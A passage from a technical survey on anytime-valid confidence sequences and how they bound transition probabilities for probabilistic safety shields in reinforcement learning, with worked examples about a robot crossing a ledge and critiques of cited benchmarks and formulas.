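is valid at every visit count n. For M itself, this bound is a straight line in n. David Blackwell published a bound of this kind in 1997. The designer chooses λ before the run. With λ = 0.203 and δ = 0.01, the half-width after 1,024 crossings is 0.051, the same as for a single planned look, and yet the interval is valid at every other count as well. With 50 slips in 1,024 crossings, the shield could therefore legitimately allow crossing.

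The interval is wider than necessary at other sample counts. As n grows, its half-width shrinks toward λ/8 = 0.025 but never below it. A ledge with a slip probability of 0.08 is safe enough to cross, but this bound would almost certainly never show that, however often the robot tried.

Averaging over many values of λ removes this limit. An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, provided that the weights are fixed in advance. If λ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, the average is

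∫ exp( λM_t − λ²N_t/8 ) · exp(−λ²/8)/√(8π) dλ = exp( 2M_t²/(N_t + 1) ) / √(N_t + 1).

By Ville's inequality, the right-hand side stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and writing S_n for the value of M after the nth visit gives

|S_n| < √( ((n + 1)/2) · ln( √(n + 1)/δ ) ) for all n at once.

At the ledge, with δ = 0.01 and n = 1,024, the right-hand side is 64.3. The half-width is 0.063 and the upper end of the interval is 0.112, so the shield still blocks crossing. It would have allowed crossing if there had been at most 38 slips, compared with at most 29 under quadratic spending on powers of two.

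Herbert Robbins described this normal mixture in 1970. Three years earlier, he and Donald Darling had introduced confidence sequences so that statisticians could draw conclusions without committing to a sample size. In a companion paper, *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), Howard, Ramdas and colleagues show how to tune the mixture. A normal distribution with variance 1/ρ gives the half-width

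√( (n/4 + ρ) · ln( (n/4 + ρ)/(δ²ρ) ) ) / n.

The formula above uses ρ = 1/4. At δ = 0.01, this makes the interval tightest, relative to 1/√n, after about 12 visits, when it is still far too wide to be useful. Tuning for 1,024 visits gives ρ ≈ 21.8 and reduces the half-width at that count from 0.063 to 0.056. The tuning needn't be precise. At δ = 0.05, if the actual count is 100 times the intended one, the interval is about 20 percent wider, relative to 1/√n, than at the intended count. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend tuning for a low estimate of the visit count.

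### Stopping times and hindsight

Kueffner and colleagues prove that a sequence is valid at every count if and only if it is valid at every stopping time. Howard and colleagues add that the guarantee extends to all random times, including those that an observer could recognise only in hindsight. If the interval is wrong at any selected moment, it is wrong at some count, and the probability of that is at most δ. An engineer may therefore read the complete log after the run and quote the interval from whichever moment suits her.

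Someone who picks the best moment afterwards can still rely on the bound on the probability of error, but not on the bound on the supermartingale's expected value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) defines an e-process as a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time under the hypothesis being tested. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 euro and repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin, so that her wealth doubles or falls to 0. Her expected wealth is at most 1 at every stopping time. But her peak wealth is 2^k with probability 1/2^(k+1), so its expected value is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which is infinite.

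*Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) states that the error guarantee holds "regardless of whether, and how often, researchers inspect the data". Each resynthesis of the shield counts as such an inspection. The designer can resynthesize after every step, once a night, or whenever the robot has just slipped, and the probability that the ledge interval ever excludes the true transition probability stays at most δ.

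### Stitching

The Gaussian average gives a half-width that shrinks like √(ln n / n), slightly slower than the half-width on a powers-of-two grid with quadratic spending. Stitching reaches the faster rate without holding the interval fixed between grid points. It divides the counts into epochs, for example from each power of two to the next, and gives each epoch a share of δ, as on a grid. Within each epoch, it uses one of the straight lines above. Ville's inequality covers all the counts in an epoch, so the union bound is needed only across epochs.

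Howard and colleagues choose each line to be tightest at the geometric middle of its epoch, which makes it equally loose at both ends. With doubling epochs, it is only 1.5 percent loose there. On a powers-of-two grid, the interval just before the next grid point uses only half the data, so it is 41 percent wider than a newly computed interval with the same error share.

For variables between 0 and 1, their closed formula gives a half-width of

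0.85 √( ( ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ) ) / n ).

Apart from constants, this is √( (ln ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n ). But within a robot's lifetime, the constants matter more than the rate. At the ledge, the half-width after 1,024 crossings is 0.070, wider than the 0.063 from the untuned Gaussian average. The stitched formula becomes narrower only after about 350,000 crossings. Howard and colleagues don't recommend it in practice unless a simple closed form is essential. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) likewise calls the improved rate mostly of theoretical interest.

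### Using the observed variance

Exploiting the rarity of slips helps much more at the ledge. An empirical Bernstein sequence does this without knowing p. Before each visit, the program predicts the outcome Y with a number ŷ between 0 and 1, such as the frequency observed so far. It then measures time by the sum of the squared prediction errors (Y − ŷ)², instead of the n/4 used by the Gaussian average.

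The proof by Howard and colleagues rests on an inequality for numbers x ≥ −1 and 0 ≤ λ < 1:

exp( λx − ψ(λ)x² ) ≤ 1 + λx, where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Setting x = Y − ŷ, one finds that each visit multiplies the process exp( λM − ψ(λ) Σ(Y − ŷ)² ) by a factor whose expected value is at most

exp( λ(ŷ − p) ) · ( 1 − λ(ŷ − p) ).

This is at most 1 because 1 − z never exceeds e^(−z), so the process is a supermartingale however poor the predictions are. Poor predictions widen the interval but don't affect its guarantee.

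After 1,024 crossings with 50 slips, the squared errors add up to about 48, compared with n/4 = 256. At δ = 0.01, the stitched version has a half-width of about 0.042 and an upper end of 0.091. The shield may now allow crossing based on the same record that was insufficient under the Gaussian average, and the interval is still valid at every sample count.

Putting the observed variance straight into the Gaussian formula isn't valid. Howard and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 observations each. For an event with probability 0.01, the resulting intervals excluded the true value too often. The empirical Bernstein sequence was only slightly wider in large samples, and its guarantee held. The sequence based on Hoeffding's lemma was valid but far too wide.

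The endpoints of an asymptotic confidence sequence only approach those of a valid sequence as the data accumulate, so they carry no guarantee at low counts. A shield needs a non-asymptotic sequence because low counts are where it is most likely to make a serious mistake about what to permit. *SLOACI* derives both kinds for its experiments.

### Betting against a candidate value

Ville's inequality also permits a more direct construction, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas develop in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). Li, Li and Dai (2023), in *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion*, explain it as the accumulation of wealth in a game. For each candidate value q of the slip probability, a gambler starts with 1 euro and bets against q. Before each crossing she chooses a number b from the record so far, and the outcome Y multiplies her wealth by

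1 + b(q − Y).

The bettor must keep her bet b small enough that the factor multiplying her wealth can't be negative. If q is the true probability, this factor is 1 on average, so her wealth is a nonnegative martingale. The confidence set consists of all values q for which her wealth from betting against q has not yet reached 1/δ.

Suppose she believes that the slip probability is 0.05 and wants to disprove 0.10. With b = 5/9, a slip halves her wealth and a safe crossing raises it by 5.6 percent. After 50 slips in 1,024 crossings, she has about 66 million euros. If each end of the interval gets δ/2, she needs 200 euros to exclude 0.10, which she reaches after about 300 crossings at this slip frequency. If the true slip probability is above 0.10, her wealth shrinks on average, and the probability that she ever reaches 200 euros is at most 0.005. This one bet therefore limits the probability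 that the shield ever unblocks a ledge that is too dangerous.

The result depends on how well she guesses the slip probability. If she had believed it was 0.01, she would have lost 90 percent of her wealth at each slip and had almost nothing left after the same 1,024 crossings. The shield would keep a safe ledge blocked, but its error guarantee would still hold. She can reduce this risk by using the record to update her belief before each crossing, as long as she bets before seeing the outcome.

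The table compares the bounds at the ledge for δ = 0.01. All of them are valid at every sample count. The last column assumes that the slip frequency stays at 0.0488.

| Bound | Upper end after 1,024 attempts | Attempts needed to allow crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Stitched formula | 0.119 | about 1,960 |
| Gaussian average, ρ = 1/4 | 0.112 | about 1,580 |
| Gaussian average, tuned for 1,024 | 0.105 | about 1,220 |
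| Straight line, tuned for 1,024 | 0.0997 | about 1,010 |
| Empirical Bernstein, stitched | 0.091 | about 750 |
| Betting on 0.05 | 0.074 | about 300 |

For a two-sided interval, the gambler can split her money between bets that the true value is below q and bets that it is above q. *CELEUS* (2026) combines two such processes to evaluate language models on a fixed pool of items, selecting samples based on earlier results. As Kueffner and colleagues point out, betting-based confidence sequences usually have no closed formula, and the computation per update grows in proportion to the number of past samples. Transition counts are simple enough that the right choice of bets avoids this growth.

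### Why no method shrinks faster

The argument from the law of the iterated logarithm covers only intervals that contain the observed frequency, so it does not rule out another estimate with a faster rate than √(ln ln n / n). Farrell ruled this out in 1964 for a standard class of models that includes coin tossing. Duchi and Haque (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, prove the limit with a different method that also covers many other models.

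The idea is to encode an infinite string of binary digits in the unknown probability. Each digit shifts the probability by a third as much as the digit before it, so two probabilities whose strings first differ at digit k are 3^(−k) apart, up to a constant factor. Once the interval's half-width is less than half that distance, an observer can read off the first k digits. An observer with a valid confidence sequence would therefore read all the digits correctly with joint probability at least 1 − δ.

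Telling apart two probabilities that are 3^(−k) apart takes a number of observations proportional to 9^k. If the half-width shrank like 1/√n, the observer would have to read digit k after some fixed multiple of 9^k observations. The probability of misreading each digit, given that the earlier digits were right, would then stay above some positive constant. But these probabilities must add up to at most δ/(1 − δ) over infinitely many digits. So for infinitely many digits, the observer needs about 9^k ln k observations. Since n is roughly 9^k, k is proportional to ln n, and the extra factor ln k is about ln ln n. Taking the square root gives the rate that stitching achieves.

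The theorem limits the rate over an endless run but not the width at any one count, so the straight line could match the single planned look at 1,024 crossings. Howard and colleagues prove a related result for the Gaussian average. Some processes that satisfy the inequality in Hoeffding's lemma cross the Gaussian bound with probability arbitrarily close to δ. A designer who knows nothing beyond that inequality can narrow the intervals at some counts only by widening them at others.

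## Confidence sequences for whole successor distributions

Hoeffding's lemma holds for every variable between 0 and 1, but a slip is recorded as either 0 or 1, so the designer can use the exact probability of a record instead. If the slip probability is q, a record of n crossings with k slips has probability q^k (1 − q)^(n − k). Using this probability gives much narrower intervals for rare events. The method also extends from a single transition to all the successors of a state-action pair, which robust value iteration requires.

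### A likelihood ratio for one transition

The gambler who believed in a slip probability of 0.05 and bet against 0.10 multiplied her wealth by 0.05/0.10 at each slip and by 0.95/0.90 at each safe crossing. Her wealth was a likelihood ratio: the probability of the record under 0.05, divided by its probability under 0.10. A gambler with no good guess can spread her first euro evenly over all values u between 0 and 1. Her wealth from betting against q is then

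M_n(q) = ∫ u^k (1 − u)^(n − k) du / ( q^k (1 − q)^(n − k) ), integrated from 0 to 1.

Kueffner and colleagues call this method BetaTest, because spreading the euro evenly amounts to a uniform Beta prior. It has the same effect as predicting a slip with probability û = (k + 1)/(n + 2) before each crossing and multiplying the wealth by û/q after a slip or (1 − û)/(1 − q) after a safe crossing. If q is the true slip probability, the expected factor is

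q · û/q + (1 − q) · (1 − û)/(1 − q) = 1,

so the wealth is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a shield that discards a candidate q only when M_n(q) exceeds 1/δ keeps the true value at every count with probability at least 1 − δ.

The integral equals 1 divided by (n + 1) times the number of ways to place k slips among n crossings. The shield therefore keeps q as long as

Pr( exactly k slips in n crossings, if the slip probability is q ) ≥ δ/(n + 1).

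Each update requires only the two counts, so it takes no longer after a million crossings than after ten. The logarithm of M_n(q) is convex in q and has its minimum at the observed frequency, so the remaining candidates form an interval, and a program can find its endpoints by bisection.

With 50 slips in 1,024 crossings and δ = 0.01, the interval runs from about 0.026 to 0.082. The shield allows crossing, and the guarantee holds at every count. At this slip frequency, the shield would have allowed crossing after about 470 attempts, compared with 750 for the stitched empirical Bernstein sequence and 300 for the gambler who happened to guess 0.05. After 1,024 crossings, the evenly spread euro has grown to about 1.1 million euros against 0.10, while the gambler's euro has grown to 66 million. The gambler has almost 60 times as much because the evenly spread bet doesn't rely on knowing the slip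 probability. This ratio grows only like √n, and the interval depends on its logarithm.

M_n(q) is also the reciprocal of the posterior density at q under a uniform prior. The shield thus discards a value once its posterior density has fallen below δ times its prior density. Unlike a credible interval's guarantee, this interval's guarantee holds for each environment separately, whatever the prior, so a poor prior only makes the interval wider.

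Kueffner and colleagues also test a version that predicts each outcome with its observed frequency so far. With the formula as printed, if the first crossing is safe, the predicted slip probability stays at 0 until the first slip, which then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0. The wealth can never recover, so the interval remains [0, 1] forever, which is valid but useless. Their program presumably smooths the frequency, since this version did well in their experiments.

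### Why rare slips need fewer attempts

The evidence against q grows on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence per crossing,

kl(p̂, q) = p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln( (1 − p̂)/(1 − q) ).

Hoeffding-type bounds replace the divergence with 2(p̂ − q)², which is never larger, by Pinsker's inequality. For p̂ = 0.0488 and q = 0.10, the divergence is 0.0176 and 2(p̂ − q)² is 0.0052, so each crossing counts more than three times as much when the bound uses the divergence. After 1,024 crossings, the shield could then allow crossing with up to 65 slips, whereas the untuned Gaussian average permits only 38.

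For a fair coin, the likelihood-ratio interval is barely narrower than the one from the Gaussian average. With 512 heads in 1,024 tosses, its half-width is 0.062 instead of 0.063. The difference is greatest when no failures have been observed. After 1,024 crossings without a slip, the likelihood ratio gives an upper end of 0.011 for the slip probability, while the Gaussian average still gives 0.063.

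*Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* introduces UCRL3, which also makes use of small variances. It keeps a candidate q only if q satisfies both a Bernstein bound, which uses the candidate's own variance q(1 − q), and a version of the Gaussian average sharpened for yes-or-no outcomes. Both bounds hold at every count. If the whole δ = 0.01 goes to the slip probability, the interval's upper end at the ledge is about 0.106, and the shield still blocks crossing.

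### Betting on all successors at once

Suppose a state-action pair has m possible successors, which have appeared k₁, …, k_m times in n visits. One can give each transition its own interval with error probability δ/m. Alternatively, the gambler can bet against an entire distribution Q, spreading her euro evenly over all distributions on the m successors. This is a uniform Dirichlet prior, and her prediction for successor r is (k_r + 1)/(n + m). If Q is true, each visit multiplies her wealth by a factor with mean

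Σ Q(r) · û(r)/Q(r) = Σ û(r) = 1, summed over the successors r.

Kueffner and colleagues prove that such a set of distributions is valid at every count, however the predictions depend on the past. With the uniform prior, the shield keeps Q as long as

Pr( the observed counts, if Q is true ) ≥ δ / C, where C = (n + m − 1)! / ( n! (m − 1)! ).

C is the number of different tables of counts that n visits can produce. With two successors it is n + 1, as before.

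A bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence follows quickly. The probability of the counts under Q equals their probability under the observed frequencies, times exp(−n KL(p̂, Q)), where KL(p̂, Q) = Σ p̂(r) ln( p̂(r)/Q(r) ). The first factor is at most 1, so every Q that the shield keeps satisfies

n KL(p̂, Q) ≤ ln(1/δ) + ln C.

*Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound that holds at all counts at once. It has the slightly larger (m − 1) ln( e(1 + n/(m − 1)) ) in place of ln C. The paper's algorithm simulates runs from the current state until it can recommend a nearly optimal action, so it needs sets that remain valid when the data determine when to stop. At the ledge, this bound gives an upper end of 0.090, compared with 0.082 for the exact ratio.

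In their experiments, Jonsson and colleagues used the threshold ln(1/δ) + ln n, which is smaller than the one in their proof, and the recommended action's error was always within the target precision. This is weak evidence about coverage, because at a target precision of 1 the largest error in 200 simulations was 0.06. The intervals could have been wrong quite often without pushing an error above the target.

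UCRL2 and similar algorithms instead bound the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute errors over all successors. Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence bound into an L1 bound, since the distance is at most √(2 KL(p̂, Q)), but the conversion loses the divergence bound's advantage for rare events. At the ledge, it raises the upper end of the interval from 0.090 to 0.127.

It is better to bound the error for every group of successors, as UCRL2 does. A group and its complement have the same error, so 2^(m − 1) − 1 groups are enough. Giving each an equal share of δ and applying the Gaussian average yields

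The bound ‖p̂ − P‖₁ < √( 2(n + 1) ln( (2^(m − 1) − 1) √(n + 1) / δ ) ) / n holds for all n at once.

### The sets inside robust value iteration

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses a confidence set only to find the largest expected next risk, Σ Q(r) β(r), over all distributions Q in the set. The shape of the set determines how a program finds this maximum.

With separate intervals, the program serves the most dangerous successors first, as before. For an L1 ball, the worst distribution takes half the radius away from the least dangerous successors and gives it to the most dangerous one. The Dirichlet and Kullback-Leibler sets differ only in size, so the same calculation works for both. The worst distribution has the form

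Q(r) proportional to k_r / (η − β(r)), with η greater than every β(r).

When η is very large, these probabilities are the observed frequencies. As η falls towards the largest risk, more probability moves to the dangerous successors, and the divergence from the observed frequencies increases steadily. The program therefore only has to search for the single η at which the distribution reaches the edge of the set. Jonsson and colleagues solve the same problem with Newton's method, in time proportional to the number of successors times the logarithm of the precision.

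Kueffner and colleagues call this procedure ValueTest when it uses the likelihood-ratio set. It bounds the expected next value without first computing an interval for each transition. Suppose the earlier frequencies for "climb down", 0.05 for a fall, 0.20 for gravel and 0.75 for the path, now come from 20,000 descents. At δ = 0.01 the search ends at η ≈ 6.5. The worst distribution is 0.058, 0.203 and 0.739, with a risk of 0.099, so the shield allows the descent.

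The table compares the four kinds of set for this action and for a pair with 50 successors. The pair's successors have each appeared 2,000 times in 100,000 visits, and their risks are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The observed frequencies alone give a risk of 0.09 for the action and 0.50 for the pair.

| Set at δ = 0.01 | Worst-case risk of "climb down" | Worst-case risk with 50 successors |
|---|---|---|
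| Likelihood ratio for the whole distribution | 0.099 | 0.518 |
| Separate likelihood-ratio intervals | 0.099 | 0.531 |
| Kullback-Leibler bound of Jonsson and colleagues | 0.102 | 0.527 |
| L1 ball from groups | 0.106 | 0.515 |

With separate intervals, many small errors can all point in the harmful direction, which matters a lot with 50 successors but little with three. The L1 ball does best in the case with 50, even though its radius grows roughly like √m, where m is the number of successors, and Meggendorfer and colleagues cite a finding that it scales poorly with that number. Its greater weakness for a shield is that it allows as much extra probability on a rare accident as on a common outcome. This makes it the worst of the four for "climb down", where a shield using it would block a descent that the likelihood ratio allows.

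All four sets give bounds that hold for every risk function β simultaneously. If the designer had fixed β before collecting data, the Gaussian average applied to the successors' risks would give 0.507 in the case with 50 successors. But β depends on the same data and changes whenever the shield is resynthesized. In the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent also chooses how to distribute its remaining violation budget over the successors, and the shield checks that choice with the same kind of maximum. All these calculations are valid whenever the set contains the true distribution, so a single δ covers them.

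### The 2026 benchmark

Kueffner and colleagues first tested their methods on single distributions with 2, 5, 10 or 50 successors, ranging from nearly uniform to strongly uneven. For each type they generated 20 distributions and 40 random value functions, drew 100,000 samples and measured the width of the resulting bounds on the expected value. ValueTest was always among the best. It sometimes beat Clopper-Pearson intervals that used the whole error probability at a single count, because those intervals bound each transition separately. The comparison didn't include L1 balls.

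They then measured how many samples each method needed to estimate the highest probability of reaching a goal to a given precision. The models had between 62 and 345,120 states. They report 320 combinations of model and method, although the 15 models and 20 methods they list make 300. They ran each combination ten times, with a limit of 120 seconds per run. To score a method, they divided the number of samples it needed on each model by the number the best method needed, then took the geometric mean over the models. A timeout counts as twice the worst method's number of samples.

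| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| BetaTest for each transition | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson on a doubling grid | 1.6 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | 2.2 |
| Hoeffding at every count, quadratic spending | 3.3 |
| Hoeffding in separate rounds, quadratic spending | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding in separate rounds, halving δ | 22 |
| Corrected 2019 baseline | 50 |

ValueTest timed out on one model, and without that model its score is 1.1. The ratio between the baseline and ValueTest is 50/1.3, or about 38, although the abstract mentions 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. Switching from Hoeffding intervals at every count to ValueTest's better confidence set accounts for a factor of 2.5. Another factor of two comes from replacing separate rounds with an algorithm that updates its bounds after every sample and uses them to guide the next choice. The remaining factor of about seven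 separates the 2019 baseline from a simpler Hoeffding method with quadratic spending. The baseline halves δ in each round, chooses actions differently and, according to the paper, uses much longer rounds.

The benchmark hardly tests large successor distributions, since no model averages more than three successors per action. Some targets were also very loose. The target for one wireless network model allowed an error of 0.9 in a probability, but a shield with θ = 0.10 needs far more precise answers. The program for ValueTest is sometimes numerically unstable, so Kueffner and colleagues round in the safe direction.

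The algorithm sampled without a shield. It visited unsafe states freely, chose whichever actions currently looked most likely to reach the goal, and returned to the start after each run. The scores therefore measure how quickly the bounds narrow when mistakes have no consequences. A shielded agent can't gather data on a blocked action as quickly, so it may not save the same number of steps.

### Successors that have never appeared

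A successor with probability 0.00001 has a 0.99 probability of not appearing in 1,024 visits, and the record is then the same as if that successor were impossible. A confidence interval can limit the successor's probability, but after any finite number of visits without it, the interval's lower end is still 0 and its upper end is still above 0.

For some safety specifications, even a tiny upper end is useless if it is above 0. Suppose the robot can wait at a charging station and has never fallen while waiting. If it waits forever, it will eventually fall with probability 1 if a fall has any positive probability at each wait, and with probability 0 if a fall is impossible. Kueffner and colleagues make the same point with a coin tossed until it shows heads. More data narrow the interval for a single wait, but the worst-case risk of waiting forever remains 1. With known support, the designer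 can rule out this risk by stating that waiting never leads to a fall.

Known support can still include successors that haven't appeared yet, and ValueTest has to account for them. The theorem of Kueffner and colleagues assigns all remaining probability to the most dangerous unseen successor but gives no formula for how much remains. That amount follows from the conditions for a maximum. Suppose the unseen successor has risk β*, higher than that of every successor seen so far. The program sets η = β* and calculates the worst distribution over the seen successors. If n KL(p̂, Q) is then below the set's limit by g, the unseen successor receives probability 1 − e^(−g/n), and the other probabilities shrink in proportion. If the limit has already been exceeded, the unseen successor receives nothing and the program searches for a larger η. A program that always made the probabilities of the seen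 successors add up to 1 would assign zero probability to a dangerous successor, such as a fall, that hasn't happened yet.

If the support is unknown, any state in the model might be a successor. In the gridworld with 225 states, a state-action pair with one observed successor has 224 unseen possible successors. After 1,024 visits, the upper confidence bound for each is 0.011. These bounds sum to about 2.5, which is no help in limiting the unseen successors' total probability because it can't exceed 1 anyway. A useful limit comes from the observed successor, since the total for the others is at most 1 minus its lower confidence bound.

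UCRL3 reduces computation by leaving out some unseen successors. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* describes how it starts from the observed successors and adds the most valuable unseen ones until the rest could contribute only a little. An agent that learns to collect reward can accept this error. A shield would have to add the omitted contribution to its risk estimate, because the accident may be among the omitted successors.

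With a known minimum probability p_min, the designer can rule out further successors once the lower confidence bounds on the observed successors' probabilities add up to more than 1 − p_min. Kueffner and colleagues suggest using part of δ, for example half, for this test. Once every pair encountered has passed the test, the program can treat the support as known and use the rest of δ to estimate the probabilities. If the number of states is also unknown, the program can reserve half of the available error probability for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on.

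This test can take a very long time. Suppose p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01 for "climb down", with half of δ set aside for finding the successors. Even if only the three observed successors shared that half, the lower ends of their intervals would not add up to 0.99 until after roughly 280,000 descents.

A direct count is much faster. There can be at most 1/p_min successors, and each fails to appear in n visits with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. By the union bound,

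Pr( some successor is missing after n visits ) ≤ (1 − p_min)^n / p_min.

This falls below 0.005 at 986 visits. The designer doesn't have to allocate any more of δ to later counts, because a successor that has appeared by visit 986 has also appeared by every later visit. The result holds even if the agent chooses its own visits, since it concerns only the first 986 entries on the pair's tape.

Using half of δ in this way reduces precision only slightly. At the ledge, the upper end of the interval for the slip probability rises from 0.082 to 0.084. A designer who knows how many successors a pair has, but not which ones, doesn't need to use any of δ for this, since the support is complete once that many have appeared.

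The choice of p_min matters much more. With p_min = 0.00001, the count needs about 1.7 million visits to each pair, and a blocked action may never get that many. With p_min = 0.01, 986 visits are enough, but the designer is then assuming that no accident has a probability between 0 and 0.01. The data can refute this assumption but can't confirm it. If a fall has probability 0.002, there is a 0.14 probability that it won't occur in 986 visits, and the shield would then treat it as impossible.

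## The failure probability of a run with many shield updates

A confidence sequence limits the probability that an interval is ever wrong. A designer also wants to know how often the robot will fall during a run in which the shield changes many times. Call a shield sound if all the intervals behind it contain their true probabilities, and suppose that a program computes K shields during the run. Three guarantees are then easy to confuse:

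Per-shield guarantee: for each k, Pr( shield k is sound ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Whole-run guarantee: Pr( all K shields are sound ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Accident-free run: Pr( the agent never violates the specification ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The per-shield and whole-run guarantees are identical when a program computes a single shield from a single data set, as in Galesloot et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al. They differ once the program updates the shield.

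Neither of them guarantees an accident-free run unless θ is 0. With θ = 0.01, a sound shield may let the robot fall in one episode out of a hundred, so the probability of 1,000 episodes without a fall can be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A designer who wants at most a 1 percent chance of any fall in 1,000 episodes could choose θ = 0.000005 and δ = 0.005, since 1,000 × 0.000005 + 0.005 = 0.01. But the robot would then need about a million attempts without a slip before the shield could allow the action, even if the shield could use all of δ on one slip probability.

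### Splitting δ over the updates

If each of K shields is unsound with probability at most δ, then the probability that at least one is unsound is at most Kδ, by the union bound. This bound is pessimistic because successive shields share most of their data. For example, if normally distributed data are tested nine times at equal intervals as they accumulate, with an error probability of 0.05 per test, the probability of at least one error is 0.19, while the union bound is 0.45.

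The overlap helps less in a shield because each transition receives only a tiny share of δ. Only a very large deviation then exceeds the limit, and it has often shrunk below the limit by the next look. With an error probability of 0.0001 per look, a normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.0006 for at least one error in nine looks, two thirds of the union bound.

A designer who knows the number of updates K in advance can give each update a failure probability of δ/K. This yields the guarantee for the whole run only if each interval is valid at its random visit count. The same condition applies to the 2019 algorithm that halves δ in each round.

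She can repair this by dividing δ over all possible counts. In a run of 10,000 episodes with at most 100 steps each, no pair can have more than a million visits. If a transition's share of δ is 0.0001, dividing that share by a million makes the Hoeffding intervals 55 percent wider. She then doesn't need to divide δ over the updates as well, because two shields computed from the same count at a pair can use the same interval.

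Using one confidence sequence per transition only requires dividing δ among the transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true transition probability at all times, so every shield in the run is sound, no matter how often or why the program recomputes the shield.

### From sound shields to accidents

To relate the confidence intervals to the probability of an accident, suppose that shield k is complete before episode k starts and stays fixed during it, and that the agent obeys the shield. Suppose also that a sound shield limits the violation probability of a whole episode to θ. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues enforces this limit, but the memoryless rule doesn't.

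The record before episode k determines whether shield k is sound. If it is, the probability of an accident in that episode, given the record, is at most θ. If it isn't, nothing better than 1 is available. Averaging over all records gives

Pr( accident in episode k ) ≤ θ · Pr( shield k is sound ) + Pr( shield k is unsound ) ≤ θ + δ.

With θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.06 per episode, so at most 60 accidents are expected in 1,000 episodes. Expected values add even when the accidents depend on one another, so the per-shield guarantee is enough here.

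The whole-run guarantee gives the same average, but we can conclude much more from it about individual runs. Suppose the program updates the shield before every episode, and in each run a different 50 of the 1,000 shields are unsound. The per-shield guarantee can then hold with δ = 0.05 even though every run has about 60 accidents. Under the whole-run guarantee, at least 95 percent of runs have only sound shields, and these runs have about ten accidents or fewer on average. In the other 5 percent, every episode could end in an accident.

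We can bound the probability of many accidents by counting only those that happen under a sound shield. Each episode adds to this count with probability at most θ, whatever happened before. The probability that the count exceeds 18 is therefore at most the probability of more than 18 successes in 1,000 independent trials with success probability 0.01, which is about 0.007. If all the shields are sound, the count includes every accident. Some shield is unsound with probability at most 0.05, so the probability of more than 18 accidents in the run is at most 0.05 + 0.007 = 0.057. The per-shield guarantee alone gives no useful bound, since it allows every run to have 60 accidents.

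### Why a sound run can have a higher accident rate

Whether later shields are sound depends on data from the current episode and later ones, so assuming that all shields in the run are sound uses information about the current episode's outcome. We therefore cannot conclude from this assumption alone that each episode has an accident probability of at most θ.

Suppose that θ = 0.10, the slip probability is exactly 0.10, and the robot crosses the ledge once per episode. After 29 crossings, the program computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper end with error probability 0.05. This falls below 0.10 only if the robot has never slipped, which has probability 0.047. In every run where the upper end is correct, the robot has slipped at least once. Among these runs, the probability of a slip in the first episode is

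0.10 / (1 − 0.047) = 0.105.

Leaving out the runs with a misleading interval also leaves out the luckiest runs. In general,

Pr( accident in episode k, given that all shields are sound ) ≤ Pr( accident in episode k and shield k is sound ) / Pr( all shields are sound ) ≤ θ / (1 − δ).

With θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the conditional bound is 0.0105, so the mistake hardly matters. But if the whole-run error probability could be as high as 0.9, the bound would be ten times θ.

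### Adaptive probabilistic shielding

For one configuration of the adaptive method by Brorholt and colleagues, the union bound gives a bound of 0.9 on the run's failure probability. Their program computes a shield before the first episode, when the table of counts is empty, and again every 1,000 episodes. Between updates, the agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term reward in each state. The program uses δ = 0.1 for the Hoeffding intervals at every update and divides it among the transitions but not among the updates.

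Brorholt and colleagues say that the run behind one of their figures lasted 10,000 episodes. If the other runs are as long, the program computes ten shields, nine of which use data, and the union bound on the failure probability is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. They also test updates every 250 episodes. At that length, 39 updates use data, and the bound is 3.9, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. Even the bound of 0.9 holds only if each interval is valid at its random sample count.

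The printed interval formula also lacks a square root, giving the half-width as ln(2/δ)/(2n) where Hoeffding's inequality gives √( ln(2/δ)/(2n) ). After 1,024 crossings at δ = 0.01, the printed formula gives a half-width of 0.0026 instead of 0.051, and the interval would miss a slip probability of 0.05 in about seven runs out of ten. The results suggest this is only a misprint. Brorholt and colleagues report that the Hoeffding estimator sometimes fails to become precise enough because it needs more data than the others, which would be unlikely with intervals this narrow.

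By default, however, their program doesn't use Hoeffding's inequality. It uses linearly updating intervals, the Bayesian scheme from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Each transition starts with a prior interval that has the weight of five to ten invented observations, with the lower weight applying when the data contradict the interval. If the prior interval runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, then after k slips in n crossings the new interval runs from about

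k/(n + 10) to (k + 10)/(n + 10).

The interval's width shrinks like 1/n, but the random error of the observed frequency shrinks only like 1/√n. At the ledge, 50 slips in 1,024 crossings give an interval from 0.048 to 0.058. If the true slip probability is 0.05, fewer than half of runs of this length produce an interval that contains it. The upper end is too low in about 8 percent of runs after 1,024 crossings and in about 45 percent after 100,000. Coverage therefore falls with more data even though the estimate improves, so the default shields lack even the per-shield guarantee.

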